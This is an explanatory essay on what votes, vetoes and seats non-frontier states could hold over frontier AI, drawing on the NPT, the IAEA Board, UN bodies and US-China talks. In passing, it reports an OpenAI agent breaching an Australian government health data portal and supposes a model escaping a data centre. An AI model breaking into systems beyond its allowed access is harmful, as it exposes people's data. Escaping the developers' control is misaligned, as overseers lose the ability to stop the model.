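# Decision rights for non-frontier states in governing frontier AI development

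## What decision rights are, and which ones non-frontier states hold now

A decision right is a formal power to take, block or shape a decision. Shareholders hold decision rights in a company, and governments hold them in bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. The term comes up in AI governance because only a few countries have companies able to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, but these systems affect everybody. Some published proposals would give the remaining countries votes, vetoes or board seats over how the leading countries develop and deploy frontier AI. The value of these rights would depend on details such as how votes are counted and what happens when there is no agreement.

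### Frontier and non-frontier states

A frontier state is one whose companies or agencies develop frontier AI. At the end of 2026, that mainly means the United States and China. All other countries are non-frontier states, including both Chad and the Netherlands, whose industry supplies machines for making advanced chips. A middle power is a non-frontier state with enough money, market, talent or industry to bargain with the frontier states. Britain is a borderline case because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but its parent company is American.

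*Capability club*, a February 2026 commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), reports that the United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. It counts 73 cutting-edge models from the two countries in 2024, against 13 from the rest of the world. That count is two years old and doesn't account for differences in model strength, so spending may be a better guide. American technology giants expected to invest some $650 billion in AI in 2026, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. The European Union's programme for large AI computing centres totals €20 billion, according to ECFR. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a year of corporate spending and the second is a public programme, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap.

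Poorer countries face a further problem because they often depend on systems that they cannot build, inspect, audit or adapt, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), which summarises the findings of a United Nations panel of scientists. A government that cannot inspect a model will struggle to cast an informed vote on whether a company should release it.

An episode in June 2026 showed that states can have access to a frontier model without any right to decide whether they keep it. Anthropic, an American AI company, had extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government told the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government later lifted the restriction. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the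 AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) describes the affair as a reminder of how far the world depends on the American government for frontier AI.

### The ladder of rights

Rights over a decision vary in strength. A hypothetical body of twenty states, including Chile, can illustrate the differences. Each state has one vote, and the body approves decisions about frontier AI by a two-thirds majority, which requires at least fourteen votes. It decides on training runs (the long computations that produce a model), the deployment of finished models, and the release of model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who holds them can run it with enough compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that AI needs.

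| Right, weakest first | What the holder gets | An example |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Notice of a decision | Chile learns a month ahead that a company will release a model's weights |
| To be consulted | A hearing, which the decider may ignore | Chile objects to the release; the company's government reads the objection and goes ahead |
| To propose | A place on the agenda | Chile tables a rule that outside experts must test every model before deployment |
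| To vote | A share in the count | Chile votes against a training run and loses, fifteen to five |
| To block with others | A stop, if enough allies join | Chile and six others vote against the run, which gets only thirteen votes |
| To veto alone | A stop without allies | Chile refuses the release of a model's weights, and nineteen votes in favour do not help |
| To hold a physical control | A stop that works even when others ignore the rules | Chile hosts the data centre and cuts the power to a training run |

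The rights to be informed and to be consulted are not, strictly speaking, decision rights, because the decider can still proceed as planned. They are still useful. For example, a state that gets a month's notice of a model's release can use that time to patch hospital computers.

The table also makes the ranking look more exact than it is. A state may gain less from a vote that never changes a result than from a hearing with a government that wants access to its market. A physical control need not be a legal right, so a country with no seat on any decision-making body can hold one if the leaders need something on its territory, though they may eventually find another supplier. The powers in the last three rows can only block action. To pass a new safety rule, a state has to propose it and win thirteen more votes, which vetoes can't supply.

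The value of a block depends heavily on the default, meaning what happens if the body decides nothing. Suppose its charter forbids all training runs above a certain size unless fourteen members approve. Seven cautious members can then keep a run from starting. If the charter instead lets companies train whatever they like unless fourteen members forbid it, seven members friendly to the company can protect the run, and the cautious states need fourteen votes to stop it. The seats and the required majority are the same in both cases. A proposal to give smaller states a veto is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what happens in a deadlock.

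### What a vote can be about

The same voting rule can apply to very different matters. Votes may concern rules that all states follow, such as a ceiling on the compute in any one training run or a ban on releasing the weights of models that fail a safety test. Such rules bind Chile as much as the United States, but Chile gives up little by accepting a ceiling it could not reach, while the leading states give up a great deal. Because a treaty binds only the states that join it, each leading state can in effect exercise a veto before the first vote by staying out.

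A vote over the conduct of the leading states' own projects reaches much further into their affairs. Voters might decide whether a particular American company may start a training run next month or deploy a model it has already trained. They would need fast access to commercial secrets and possibly military ones. No international body holds this power today. The United States made a decision of this type alone when it issued its order of June 2026.

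The third possibility is a project that several governments own jointly. Its members would vote, much as a company's board does, on who directs it, what it trains and who receives the weights. A leading state may find this easier to accept because it can keep its own companies outside the project. But if better models are trained outside the project, a veto inside it does not affect them. A modest blocking minority over general rules could therefore be worth more to a non-frontier state such as Chile than a veto in the joint project.

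### The nuclear precedent

Proposals to share decisions over AI often borrow from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China). All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency to verify this. In return, Article IV promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty gives the non-nuclear states no say over the arsenals in the meantime, and they cannot amend it without the consent of all five nuclear-weapon states.

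An AI version of the NPT would ask most states to refrain from building frontier systems, or to help enforce limits on them, in return for access to the models or a share of the income. It might also offer them a say in decisions, which the NPT did not. Half a century of Article VI shows why that would be attractive. States can use a vote themselves, whereas a promise to negotiate depends on the goodwill of the party that made it. But abstaining states would have less leverage than in the nuclear case. Many countries could have built a bomb, but very few could build a frontier model, so most would give up little by promising not to.

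### What exists at the end of 2026

The European Union has legal powers over AI models on its own market, but no worldwide body can approve or stop a training run. At the global level, non-frontier states are mostly limited to receiving information, being consulted and making proposals.

The information comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025. Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation* reports that the panel has 40 members from every region. They serve as independent experts and do not represent governments. The General Assembly appoints them, so each non-frontier state has one vote on who sits on the panel. When the panel first met in March 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called its mandate intentionally broad, ranging from frontier systems to effects already under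 way in societies (United Nations, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). A preliminary report followed on 1 July, and a full assessment is due in 2027.

The panel covers a broad subject but has no power over anyone. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* noted that its role is scientific rather than regulatory. There is a decent argument for keeping it that way. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific bodies of this kind lose authority when political legitimacy and scientific independence fall out of balance. If the panel also ruled on whether a company could deploy a model, every government would have a reason to pressure its members.

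McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that the UN risks deepening the dependence it describes. He points out that the panel reports a concentration of computing power, data and talent in "a handful of firms in a handful of countries" but recommends spreading AI quickly, which would need heavy private investment. Whether or not he is right about the economics, more use of AI in poorer countries would not by itself give their governments any more say over it.

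Consultation takes place in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created alongside the panel. All UN member states, companies, researchers and civil society can take part. The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 and ended with a summary by its co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, who recorded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

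The second Dialogue, in New York on 3–4 May 2027, has a harder task. Its co-chairs, Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, which took up their posts in October 2026, must also hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priority areas. These will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) expects this task to set a precedent for what the Dialogue becomes. All four co-chairs so far come from non-frontier states, and a chair has real influence over an agenda. But if the consultations work by consensus, as UN talks commonly do, any government can hold up the text. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the American president has declared his opposition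 to "any form of globalist regulation". Holding up the text would not stop training runs.

Outside the UN, governments have met at AI summits in Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul, Paris and New Delhi (February 2026). The New Delhi Declaration is non-binding, and the commitments that frontier companies signed there are voluntary. A Mint columnist called the declaration empty language that dozens of countries could sign "without changing a thing". That criticism is harsh, but it is hard to name a model that any summit has delayed.

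Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, from the United States in December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes the group will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* outlines its contents: humans able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in, quick reporting of incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping the technology out of the hands of bad actors. Britain is using the right to propose about as well as a non-frontier state can. Burnham would still need the approval of the United States and China, according to Politico's reporting as relayed in enikos.gr's Greek article *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("Coalition of the Willing" for AI).

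Meanwhile, the two frontier states, the United States and China, had held a first round of talks on AI by 24 September 2026, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, they announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after President Trump's preferred name for AI, and Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are otherwise nearly the same. Both promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange in or by November.

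On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks, so for now the claim rests on an American official's account. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

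No other country has a seat in the US-China AI dialogue. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, China's foreign ministry describes the dialogue as an "important pathway" for global AI governance while also asking for a central UN role. Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to produce a notification system at most. Even that requires both governments to first make their own companies report incidents and then agree on how serious an incident must be. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals. Triolo's trigger would not cover that breach because it applies only to incidents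 in the US or China, and Australia cannot ask for a wider trigger within the dialogue because it is not a participant.

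## Why a state without frontier AI might be given a vote

Australia has an obvious interest in when American companies must report a break-in by one of their AI agents, but that interest may or may not entitle it to a vote. Supporters of giving non-frontier states votes rely on four arguments: that AI decisions affect these states, that they give up developing frontier AI themselves, that they contribute something the work needs, and that they can restrain a leader who would otherwise answer to nobody. The arguments support different voting rules, so anyone who appeals to all four still has to decide who gets how many votes.

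### Votes for those whom a decision affects

In political theory, the all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, write that the political scientist Robert Dahl thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion available, but worried about where it led. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results mattered so much to them. The philosopher Robert Goodin accepts roughly that conclusion and would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, adds that even an ideal democracy should limit what people vote on, though not who votes.

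Frontier AI fits the principle well. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that misuse and accidents cross borders, so national regulation may fail to protect even the country that adopts it. If a company publishes a model's weights, a criminal anywhere can use the model to attack a hospital in Chad, and Chad's government cannot recall the model. *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Erman and Furendal, 2025) concludes that AI development should arguably be under democratic control because it affects everyone.

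Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that people with more at stake should get more votes. They imagine three people voting on three proposals, each of which matters a great deal to a different person and hardly at all to the other two. Everyone supports their own proposal and opposes the others. With equal votes, all three proposals lose two to one. If votes are weighted by stakes, all three pass, and everyone gets the result they care about most. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca object that this would give more votes to people with more property. They would instead give everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions. Angell and Huseby reply that money doesn't measure the strength of an interest, and that a few poor people about to lose a site central to their way of life could outweigh a billionaire.

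Allocating votes between countries in proportion to their stakes would be very hard, because somebody would have to measure the stakes again for every decision. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, report that only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access. The price of a chatbot therefore matters little to most Chadians, but the release of a model that helps people make pathogens could matter more to them than to the Dutch, who have better hospitals. Allocating votes by population is a workable substitute, since people rather than governments have the interests at stake. Giving every state an equal vote requires the further premise that each state has an interest, such as its independence, that doesn't grow with its population.

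The principle also doesn't require a vote. Fung and Gray count the right to speak as influence, and even a decision-maker's legal duty to review the effects on others. A leading state could therefore accept the principle and offer only consultation. The case for more than consultation depends on consultation having failed, and the evidence for that is suggestive but rough. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reports that over 100 countries have no meaningful voice in AI governance. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2026) cites a survey in which only 6 of 40 countries had signed all five key declarations and initiatives on AI safety, though some of the others may not have wanted to sign.

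### Votes in return for holding back

A government that promises not to train frontier models, or let anyone else train them on its territory, helps the leading states by leaving them with fewer rivals and companies with fewer places to escape the rules. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that the need for worldwide coverage may be the strongest argument for involving more states, because bad actors can move to wherever the rules don't apply.

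The matching rule would give votes to states that refrain from building frontier models and withdraw them from any state that starts a forbidden training run. How many votes each state should get depends on why the leading states grant them. If the votes compensate states for giving up frontier AI, India should get more than Chad because it has a better chance of building a frontier model. But this would reward countries for starting AI programmes just to have something to give up. If the votes are meant to keep states from hosting forbidden training runs, they should be distributed more equally, since a company that wants to evade the rules needs only one host country.

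A vote may also be the wrong thing to offer countries in return for abstaining. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a joint project that would mostly offer them other things: cheap but restricted access to models, trade in AI products, a share of the equity, and a commitment not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Many governments would reasonably prefer these to a vote, but a leading state can stop providing them, as the United States did with access to Mythos in June 2026. The case for giving abstaining countries a vote is therefore strongest for changes to the agreement itself, such as which training runs are forbidden and when leading states may withdraw access.

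### Votes in return for contributions

Shareholders who put more money into a company usually get more votes, and some international organisations also weight their members' votes. About a fifth did so after the Second World War, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note that draws partly on conversations with language models. Commodity organisations often set the weights by exports and imports, and development banks by financial contributions. Powerful states are more willing to join such bodies, but weaker members are at greater risk of being exploited.

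Members of an AI project would also have to value contributions other than money. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need, but nobody can say exactly how much a promise to keep selling them is worth. Talent is even harder to value, because both India and the United States can claim an engineer who was educated in Bangalore and works for a company in California. Governments would probably negotiate the weights first and then find a formula to justify them.

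Contributions also justify a narrower vote than the all-affected principle does. A country that helps pay for a data centre has a good claim to a say in what happens there, but that claim doesn't extend to models that somebody else trains with other money.

### Votes to restrain a single leader

MacAskill worries that one country could use superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to establish a world dictatorship. He thinks a coalition of democracies would be safer than one democracy alone, because each member would fear losing power to the others and demand safeguards. By that reasoning, members should be able to block a short list of decisions, such as training a model to obey one government. They can stop somebody from seizing a project without directing it themselves.

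It also calls for giving only a few states a veto. Suppose each state with a veto would wrongly block a sound decision 5% of the time, independently of the others. Three such states would block about 14% of sound decisions, and twenty would block about 64%. If blocking a decision took objections from two of the three, they would block under 1% of sound decisions, but the leader would then have to win over only two states, instead of all three, to get a bad decision through.

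States with a veto need enough expertise to recognise a dangerous decision and enough independence to refuse it under pressure. Most of the countries that need protection have neither. Sean Gray, whose work Fung and Gray survey, argues that influence should go to people whom others have the power to dominate. Chad would easily qualify on that view, but it might quickly give up its veto if a major lender objected.

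### India, the Netherlands and Chad

| Reason for a vote | India | The Netherlands | Chad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions affect its people | About 97% of the three countries' votes by population, or a third if states are equal | About 1%, or a third | About 1%, or a third |
| It holds back | Has the most to give up | Has less to give up alone, more as part of a European effort | Has almost nothing to give up, but can close its territory |
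| It contributes | Engineers, a large market and some money | Chip-making machines and money | Very little |
| It can restrain a leader | Large and nuclear-armed, with no mutual-defence treaty with the United States | Has leverage over chips, but is an American ally | Needs protection more than it can provide it |

India has a serious claim on every count. The Netherlands' claim depends on contributions counting, and Chad gets a substantial vote only if all states count equally or vulnerability counts heavily. Ho and colleagues note that the Netherlands, like Japan and the United States, restricts exports of chip technology to China. Those controls show how much leverage the Netherlands has through what it can withhold, but also how closely it has followed American policy, which makes it a less convincing check on Washington.

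MacAskill's proposed founding group consists of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to the chip supply chain, namely the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Together they have less than a tenth of the world's people. MacAskill admits that the group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that it may be the only feasible way to get some meaningful international control, when the alternative is one nation making every decision. That is a reasonable defence of starting with a small group, but it gives people in countries outside it, such as Chad, no reason to regard the group's decisions as theirs.

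Combining the measures doesn't remove the conflict. *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* proposes an assembly whose votes would initially depend on both population and GDP. If each of the three countries had a vote share equal to the average of its population and GDP shares, the Dutch share would rise from about 1% to about 13%, and Chad's would fall below 1%. Moving votes towards richer countries seems inconsistent with the proposal's concern for the three billion people who are illiterate or lack internet access.

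Holding back can also weaken a country's ability to restrain a leader. A country that stays out of frontier development for ten years may lose the engineers who could tell whether the leader's model is safe. It would then lack the expertise to use the vote it earned by staying out.

It would be better to attach different rights to different decisions. Contributors could vote on a joint project's budget, states that abstain from frontier development could vote on the terms of abstention, and all states could vote on general safety rules. A few capable states could block the most dangerous decisions. Governments would then argue about which category a decision belongs to, but they wouldn't have to combine four unrelated claims into a single voting weight.

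### Emergencies and secrets

If a model escapes from a company's data centre, nobody should have to wait for three foreign ministries to respond before shutting it down. Forethought's overview cites work by the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes on the underlying trade-off, which is that a higher required majority slows decisions but leaves fewer states outvoted. MacAskill adds that a bureaucratic project could fall behind its competitors or mishandle a dangerous system.

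The need for speed is a good argument against votes on emergency shutdowns, and an even better one against vetoes over them, but it does not count against votes on general rules or restarts. States can vote in advance on a rule that lets a duty officer shut a system down immediately, and vote later on whether to restart it. Planned training runs are harder, because a month's delay could matter if a rival outside the body is catching up. It would help to set a deadline after which the run goes ahead unless enough members have objected.

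Each additional government makes secrets harder to keep because it adds people whom spies could bribe or hack. MacAskill includes the five English-speaking countries partly because they already share sensitive information with each other. Adan, Trager and colleagues (2024) take this concern seriously in *Voice and Access in AI*, although they want more influence for the "Global AI Majority", their term for the population of countries mainly in Africa, Latin America, South and Southeast Asia and parts of Eastern Europe. They note that AI's dual-use nature motivates frontier states to restrict it, and they call for safety assurance alongside wider participation.

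States don't need a model's weights to vote on whether companies may release models that fail a safety test. For a decision about one particular model, a small team with security clearance could examine it and report a pass or a fail. The risk of leaks is therefore a reason not to share weights widely or show a large assembly the full evidence on each model, but states could still vote on general rules and on who the inspectors are. A state like Chad might gain more from helping to choose an inspector it trusts than from voting on a model it can't examine.

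### Who casts the vote

A government that jails its critics could use its vote to weaken limits on AI surveillance. MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies partly for this reason, though he concedes that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. How much harm an authoritarian government could do depends on the default rule. If large training runs need approval, an authoritarian government in a blocking group can delay a project but can't force anyone to build a surveillance system. If companies may do anything that members haven't forbidden, the group can protect such a system from a ban. The risk of such misuse is a strong objection to letting a single state veto decisions, and to giving authoritarian governments votes on the values that developers train into models. It is a much weaker objection to giving them votes on technical safety rules, because autocrats also want to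 avoid dangers such as an engineered pandemic.

Governments can also trade their votes. Chad's government, for example, might support an American training run in exchange for debt relief. Such deals are ordinary diplomacy and can leave both governments better off, but other countries share the danger from the run and not the debt relief. In the earlier example of a twenty-state body that needs fourteen votes to approve a run, a buyer facing seven opponents has to win over only one. With ten opponents, it has to win over four. If one poor state holds a veto, a rival who wants to stop the run has to buy only that state's vote. Vote trading is therefore a reason not to give a lone veto to a government in urgent need of money, and not to rely on a blocking minority that is only just large enough. Spreading votes over many states makes the outcome harder to buy. Secret ballots would stop buyers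 from checking that a government had voted as agreed, but would also hide its vote from its own citizens.

States may take sides without being paid to. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how UN members formed two groups on AI, one of around 70 countries led by the United States and Morocco and another of around 80 led by China and Zambia. If these loyalties carried over to decisions about frontier AI, many of the new voters would vote with the United States or China.

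Finally, a government may not speak for its people. In Chad, a military council handed power from father to son in 2021, and the son won a disputed presidential election in 2024. India holds competitive elections, but if its government cast 1.4 billion people's votes as a block, it would be using the votes of millions who oppose it. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* recommends building public participation into AI governance, and One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes a Global AI Assembly. Both could help people be heard, but a citizens' body would have decision rights only if governments granted them.

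A disputed election is a poor reason to deny Chadians a vote, since the American president doesn't answer to them either. It is a better reason not to multiply a government's votes by its population. The objection applies less to votes earned by holding back or contributing, because these reward what the government itself does. Even a dictator can earn them by keeping illegal training runs out of his country.

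## How the IAEA Board of Governors fills its seats and decides

The founders of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which now carries out the NPT's inspections, had to decide in 1956 what should entitle a state to a vote, and they combined several criteria. Some of the 35 members of the Agency's Board of Governors hold their seats because of their nuclear technology, and other states elect the rest to represent regions. Each member has one vote. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, says its draft treaty on AI emulates this Board. One attraction of the model is that even powerful states can be outvoted, as Russia and China have been on Iran four times since June 2025.

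### Filling the seats

All of the Agency's roughly 180 member states belong to its General Conference, which meets once a year. The Board is smaller, meets more often and runs the Agency between conferences. Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, fills the Board in three steps:

1. At least sixty days before the Conference, the outgoing Board designates the ten members that are "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". Producing the raw materials, chiefly uranium and thorium, counts as part of this.
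2. The outgoing Board then goes through eight areas of the world. If an area has none of the ten, the Board designates the most advanced member there as well. In practice three areas need this, which brings the designated members to thirteen.
3. The General Conference elects 22 more. Twenty of these seats belong to particular areas, and two float between areas in Africa, Asia and the Pacific.

*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) reconstructs past Boards from the Agency's archives. One of them, the 1973 Board, shows how the formula works. It had 34 members, and China's arrival in 1984 raised the total to 35.

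| Area | Designated in 1973 | Elected seats, then and now |
|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | 0 |
| Latin America | Brazil | 5 |
| Western Europe | Britain, France, Italy, West Germany | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | Soviet Union | 3 |
| Africa | South Africa | 4 |
| Middle East and South Asia | India | 2 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | 1 |
| Far East | Japan | 1 |
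| Floating | None | 2 |

Article VI doesn't fix the Board's size at 35. If Brazil replaced a Western European country among the world's top ten in atomic energy technology, Latin America would no longer need an extra designated seat, and the Board would shrink to 34.

Designated members serve for one year, but the Board can redesignate them indefinitely. Elected members serve for two years, and those in the twenty area seats can't stand again immediately. An American delegate said in 1969 that the designated seats had in effect produced eleven permanent members.

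India, the Netherlands and Chad would fare very differently under this formula. India held a designated seat on the Boards of 1957, 1963 and 1973, and is on the 2025–26 Board. Energy News Africa's *IAEA Elects New Members To Its Governing Board* also lists the Netherlands, but the country has no permanent place and must wait its turn among the Western Europeans. Chad has to wait for one of Africa's four seats or a floating one. In 1977 Pakistan calculated that members from Africa, the Middle East and South Asia waited over nine years between terms on average, compared with less than six for members from other regions.

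### Majorities

Most decisions need a simple majority of the members present and voting, but the budget needs two thirds. At least two thirds of the Board must attend. No member has a veto. Abstentions don't count as votes, so if twenty members abstain and three vote against a resolution, four votes in favour are enough to pass it.

If all 35 members vote, an ordinary decision needs 18 votes and the budget, which requires a two-thirds majority, needs 24. The 22 elected members could therefore outvote the 13 designated members on most matters, but the designated members could block a budget, since blocking one takes only 12 votes. Belgium argued in 1985 that no reform had any chance unless it preserved this "blocking third". Going by seat numbers, the designated members have been able to block a budget under every version of the formula since 1957. The Board can also vote by simple majority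 to require two thirds for other subjects. Smaller states joining a similar AI body should look closely at such a clause, since a temporary majority could use it to let the leading states block decisions on more subjects.

The Board also appoints the head of the inspectors, the Director General, subject to the General Conference's approval. A state with little expertise of its own may benefit more from voting on this appointment than from most of its other votes.

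### How governments agreed on the formula

The United States drafted the Statute with seven other countries and sent it to 84 governments in August 1955. The Statute's first version had a Board of sixteen members: five leading contributors of technical help and nuclear material, five other large producers or contributors, and six elected members. Israel complained that no major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method".

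Twelve governments then revised the draft in Washington. South Africa was the only African country among them. Belgium, which ruled the uranium-rich Congo, argued that there would be no Agency without the countries that supplied the raw material. India's delegate warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. India also proposed dividing the world into eight areas, and the group adopted its list of areas with small changes.

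The compromise was a Board of 23 members. Ten would be designated for their advanced nuclear technology, three would represent uranium producers and suppliers of technical help, and the Conference would elect the other ten. When 86 states met in New York to approve the Statute, the twelve that had negotiated this compromise defended it. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria proposed an amendment to guarantee Africa and the Middle East two of the elected seats, but it failed. South Africa later said the vote had been tied.

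South Africa's delegate also recalled an informal understanding that the region would get two elected seats anyway. In the first election, in 1957, Egypt won a seat and Morocco lost. In 1961 the General Conference approved an amendment guaranteeing the region more seats, but at the same meeting it again failed to elect an African candidate. The Board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part without a vote, which a few members called second-class membership. The region got its guaranteed seats only when the amendment took effect in 1963. Because the informal understanding failed at the first election, states joining an AI body would be wise to have their seats written into the treaty.

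Belgium's experience shows that suppliers can lose reserved seats. An amendment that took effect in 1973 abolished the separate seats for uranium producers and suppliers of technical help. Producing uranium still counts towards a state's standing as "most advanced", but it no longer earns a seat by itself.

### How South Africa lost its seat

The Statute doesn't define "most advanced". The outgoing Board decides, and in 1977 it showed how much freedom that gives it.

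South Africa had been Africa's designated member since the first Board. It was ahead of Egypt on any technical measure. It mined uranium, had built a pilot enrichment plant and was secretly working on a bomb, while Egypt had a small research reactor. But in 1976 the General Conference asked the Board to review the designation because of apartheid, and in June 1977 the Board designated Egypt instead, without needing to amend the Statute. South Africa regained the designated seat in the 1990s, after apartheid ended.

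The Board's removal of South Africa, which most people would now say was right, shows that a technical criterion gives a state little protection if a majority wants it out. The criterion gives much stronger protection to a country at the very top in nuclear technology. In June 2026 the European Union (2026) said it was "unacceptable" that Russia, a designated member, continued to violate Ukraine's sovereignty, but acknowledged that the Board's choice of designated members rested on Article VI. To remove Russia, the Board would have to leave it out of the world's top ten and then pretend that another Eastern European country had more advanced nuclear technology.

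### Why the Board has not grown

In 1957, 23 of the Agency's 60 members (38%) sat on the Board. About 19% do now. Countries in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia began asking for more elected seats in 1977, and the Board and the General Conference referred the question back and forth for the next two decades.

China's accession went much faster. In 1984 the Board agreed to raise the number of top designated seats from nine to ten, "unanimously and even without any discussion". China took its seat that year, although the amendment didn't formally take effect until 1990. Governments seem to make room more quickly for a power they need than for weaker countries.

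In 1999, the General Conference approved an amendment that would expand the Board to 43 seats, 18 designated and 25 elected. The amendment is still not in force because it has to meet two conditions.

The amendment to Article VI of the Statute takes effect only if two thirds of the Agency's members accept it. The IAEA (2025) counted 68 of the 120 acceptances needed in June 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* has since added Niger and Senegal, for a total of 70 as of April 2026. Eight countries accepted the amendment between 2017 and 2025, or about one a year. New states joining the Agency raised the required number from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, an average of more than one a year. If the requirement keeps growing faster than acceptances, the amendment will never take effect.

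The Board and the General Conference must also each approve a list that assigns every member to an area, with 90% of those voting in favor. If all 35 Board members vote, four can block it. The list is contentious mainly because of Israel, which Arab members didn't want in the Middle East and South Asia area before a peace settlement. Mayhew asked several governments whether even a draft list existed. Some said a draft would be too sensitive to exist, and others said there were several.

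Twelve member states belong to no area and therefore can't stand for election. Kazakhstan was in that position for more than thirty years. Just before the 2025 General Conference, it announced it would run against the Philippines for the Far East seat anyway, and the members negotiated a deal that let it join the Far East group. Yet most of the twelve haven't accepted the amendment that would require every member to have an area.

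Negotiators could avoid some of this trouble by making the number of seats adjust automatically. In 1982, Spain proposed that the number of seats rise with the Agency's membership, under a formula the Board would agree on once. That proposal also failed, but a similar formula would be easier to adopt when an AI body is founded, before any state has a seat to protect.

### The votes on Iran

Iran is a non-nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, so it must let inspectors account for its nuclear material. On 12 June 2025 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*), the Board found that Iran had broken this obligation. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the finding. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in. Iran then kept inspectors out of the damaged sites, according to South Asian Daily. The Board responded in November by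 demanding information about Iran's uranium "without delay".

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained | Votes in favour from outside the five nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Iran is in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | 16 |
| November 2025 | Iran must report on its uranium and bombed sites | 19 | 3 | 12 | 16 |
| June 2026 | Iran must declare its stocks and admit inspectors | 21 | 3 | 10 | 18 |
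| September 2026 | The Agency will report Iran to the UN Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | 20 |

The last column subtracts the United States, Britain and France, which sponsored all four resolutions with Germany. Russia, China and Niger cast the three no votes in November 2025 and on both 2026 resolutions. The totals are below 35 because not every member took part. In June 2026, for example, the Board didn't allow Venezuela to participate, according to Reuters' *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026).

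These votes show that states without nuclear weapons can decide an outcome when the nuclear powers disagree. The three Western nuclear powers could outvote Russia and China by only three to two, so nearly all of the majority came from other members. Even if every abstaining member had voted against, all four resolutions would have passed, the closest by 19 to 15.

The Board had the same 35 members in November 2025 and September 2026, but support rose from 19 to 23 and abstentions fell from 12 to 8. On balance, four governments that had stayed neutral decided to support the sponsors. Some of the supporters are surely American allies who voted as Washington wanted, but the sponsors had to win those four votes one at a time.

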